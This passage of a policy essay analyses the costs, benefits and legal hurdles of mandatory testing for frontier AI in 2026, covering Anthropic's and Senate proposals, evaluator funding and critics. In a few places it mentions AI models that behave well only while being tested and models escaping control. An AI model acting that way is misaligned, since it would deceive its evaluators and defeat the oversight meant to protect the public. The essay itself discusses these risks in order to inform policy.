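But reviewers might not believe the $4bn benefit, since a one-in-ten chance of a $4bn disaster at each of ten releases means one such disaster a year on average. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that none of the incidents that leading developers recently disclosed did more than $1bn of damage. If the reviewers reduced the chance to one in 50, the benefit would fall to $800m and the rule would fail. The agency could reply that developers did test those models, and that newer ones can do more damage. It could also report the break-even probability and explain why it thinks the true one is higher.

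An agency may be unable to issue a rule even if the rule's benefits exceed its costs. President Trump's January 2025 order requires agencies to identify ten rules to repeal for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs with the savings. The agency would need to save $2.7bn elsewhere, however much harm the tests prevented. The order exempts rules on national security, which gives agencies good reason to present frontier tests as protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

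Companies can then challenge the rule in court, where judges consider whether the agency had the authority to make it and gave sensible reasons for its choices. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on how shareholders nominate directors because the agency had assessed its economic effects badly. A testing rule would be vulnerable if the agency ignored the delays testing would cause or did not consider whether a cheaper safeguard would work as well.

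Courts don't always require agencies to quantify a rule's benefits. Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, has suggested that a court would uphold a rule costing $600m to prevent a financial crisis even if the agency couldn't quantify the benefit. An AI catastrophe would also be rare, very costly and hard to predict from past cases. An agency that admitted this difficulty and explained its reasoning would probably have a fair chance of winning in court.

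### Who pays in the end

The company billed for a test doesn't necessarily bear the cost. A one-off cost such as an audit doesn't change a developer's most profitable price, so the developer's owners pay at first. Later, investors may put less money into new models, and customers may then get fewer of them.

A safeguard that runs on every request is more likely to raise prices. Suppose one adds $1 a month to the cost of serving each subscriber. If every developer needs it and competition is strong, prices will rise by nearly $1. If only one developer needs it, that developer will absorb most of the cost, because it can't raise its price much without losing customers. Whatever subscribers pay towards the safeguard is already part of its cost, so an analyst shouldn't count it again.

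Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue from small companies. A $2m audit is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10bn a year and 20% for one that takes in $10m. Most frontier rules therefore exempt small developers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed covering only developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research and development.

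A threshold like this removes most of the burden on start-ups but creates a jump in costs. If complying cost $20m a year, a company earning $510m would spend about 4% of its revenue on it, while one earning $490m might spend nothing. Some companies just below the line might choose not to grow or split their business in two.

Open-weight developers have an extra difficulty because other companies can host their models and charge for them without having to help pay for testing. A revenue threshold would exempt many of these developers, but low revenue doesn't make a model less dangerous. The spending threshold would cover the largest of them.

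Taxpayers pay for much of the testing by government institutes. CSIS reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access. Developers still supply staff time and computing power. In the six-week example, if the public paid the whole $20m, the developer would still lose $300m from the delay and users would still lose $150m.

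There is a good case for some public money, because test methods and results help companies that didn't pay for them. Suppose a better way to catch models that behave well only during tests would cost $10m to develop and save each of five developers $4m. Together they would gain $10m after paying for it, but none of them would spend $10m alone to save $4m. A government could pay, or the developers could contribute $2m each. When the British institute tests an American model, British taxpayers fund information that protects people in other countries too.

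Who pays the evaluators also affects how far people can trust the results. A bill Anthropic drafted in October would let developers pay outside evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which relays a Reuters report. An evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. In its framework, Anthropic suggested paying evaluators from public money or a common industry fund, and assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random.

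### Could AI make compliance cheap?

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI progress will reduce the cost of regulating AI. AI agents could run many of the tests, look for weaknesses in other models, write reports and file incident notices. The paper proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI tools had brought the cost of complying below a set level, so that small companies would never face the full expense.

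The argument is convincing for paperwork. But in the six-week example, cutting the cost of the tests by 90% would save the developer only $18m out of $320m. Automated tests that took two weeks instead of six would save much more, cutting the developer's loss from delay from $300m to about $100m, and users would lose less too.

Automation won't lower some costs. As the paper acknowledges, it can't shorten a waiting period that the law sets at a fixed number of days. AI agents also can't guard a data centre, and some tests need people.

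A trigger might also take effect only after the harm it was meant to prevent, because the same progress that makes compliance cheap may make models more dangerous. Developers would build many of the tools, and they might be slow to improve them if doing so would bring a rule into force. And if a model helps to test its successor, the two may share flaws that the tests miss. Triggers would be safer for reports and routine checks than for tests for catastrophic risks.

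### The proposals of late 2026

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed treating frontier models rather like aircraft. A government agency or licensed private testers would test the most powerful ones for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei accepted that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to weigh a rule's advantages and drawbacks well.

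The bill Anthropic circulated in October was narrower. Baker Botts explains that the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1bn of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge.

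These conditions make false alarms less likely and misses more likely. A judge might protect users from losing a useful model because of an official's mistake or political grudge. But a model would normally stay available while the court decided, and the government would have to show that the danger was close. In an earlier example, a 5% chance of $10bn in damage justified a test, but a court might not consider it a near-term risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

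*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on overall progress. Companies would assess risks when they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at launch. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that regulators could block training or internal use as well as releases, and that only frontier companies would have to comply.

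The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During that time, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones, except for work on safety. It could still sell the model, so customers wouldn't have to wait for it, unlike in the example of the six-week delay. They would lose out later, when the next models arrived late.

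Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much a wait applied to every improvement from January 2027 would delay advanced AI. AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. These are the middle values of very wide ranges from a model built by his own group, the AI Futures Project.

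If all AI products were delayed by two months, American users would lose roughly $9bn to $12bn a year. This extends the earlier estimate of $6bn to $8bn for a six-week delay. Whether that is too much depends on how much safer two months would make the later models, which nobody has estimated well.

OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* called Amodei's November plan more detailed than what OpenAI and other large companies had proposed. A general call for national rules doesn't specify how long tests would take or who would pay for them, so outsiders can't estimate what the rules would cost.

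Senate negotiators were debating a duty of care for AI developers. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a Reuters report. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft bill would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

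The duty resembles negligence law but applies before anyone gets hurt. It could therefore cover harm that victims can't trace or that a developer couldn't afford to pay for. Like a court, the secretary would have to decide what is reasonable, and a good law would specify whether losses to users and outsiders count.

Overriding state laws would save some money. If five states each required a different report costing $1m, replacing them with a single federal report at the same price would save a developer $4m. But a weak federal law could remove protections worth far more than that. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked the Senate to require independent audits and to let states go further. Lotz reports that Amodei took a similar position in his essay, calling for a federal law that is mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". The bill his company had circulated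 six weeks earlier would have overridden some state laws.

None of these federal plans had become law by the start of December. The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees support in both parties for safety rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain while a Republican is president.

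### Queues, China and capture

In August, David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the idea of an AI regulator. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that he predicted long queues for model approval, like those at an American Department of Motor Vehicles. Sacks also argued that China wouldn't accept similar limits and that Anthropic wanted rules only it could easily follow.

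Queues for testing are a real danger. An agency that tests one model at a time, for six weeks each, can test fewer than nine a year. If developers submitted twelve, more than three would still be waiting at the end of the year, and a model submitted then would wait about 20 weeks for its test to start. That delay could cost its developer about $1bn in profit, based on the figures in the example. A second team of testers would end the queue for a small fraction of that amount, so the risk of queues is a better argument for funding the agency properly than for having no tests.

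The China objection depends partly on how long the rules delay American companies. A delay of two or three months would use up part of the American lead, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months. The rules would also prevent less harm if a Chinese developer soon released an equally dangerous model. Kahn points out in reply that some of China's AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones, but labelling doesn't delay a model's release. Diario TI reports that Amodei would combine the rules with controls on chip exports and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres.

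Amodei responded to the concern about regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and spare smaller ones. The thresholds support his claim, whatever the company's motives. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, which shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But a frontier company can lose hundreds of millions of dollars while it waits for approval, and a restaurant waiting for an inspection does not.

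A speed limit would also be hard to verify. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside each company could see the difference, but they would be much less help with a foreign developer that refused to let them in.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Lifland supports compulsory tests but wants a longer wait and limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that tests and audits would have much effect, because the main developers already test their models and could formally comply with a rule without changing what they do. If he is right, the rules would add little cost and bring little benefit. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar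 and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would avoid the cost of repeated tests, but people would get none of the benefits of such systems while it lasted.

### What each proposal would make developers pay

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill from a House Democrat that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The bill would make developers pay for the harm itself, rather than for preventing it as most of the other proposals would.

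| Proposal | Cost that developers would bear | Cost that others would still bear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory outside tests | Fees, staff time and profit lost through delay | What users lose while they wait |
| Power to block a model | Profit from that model | Its value to honest users |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Slower research | Later arrival of better models |
| Duty of care | Reasonable precautions and proof of them | Harm that happens despite reasonable care |
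| Easier lawsuits | Compensation for more of the harm | Harm that nobody can trace or the firm can't pay for |
| Publicly funded evaluators | Staff time and delay, but not fees | Fees, which taxpayers pay |

In the six-week example, a developer that had to compensate everyone for the full $400m of harm would spend $320m on testing without a mandate. Compulsory tests would get the same result even where victims can't prove their cases or the developer can't pay.

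Lawsuits can also complement required tests. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from liability. A developer that had run the tests would then still have a reason to address dangers they didn't cover. It wouldn't pay twice for the same harm, because victims could sue only over harm the tests had failed to prevent.
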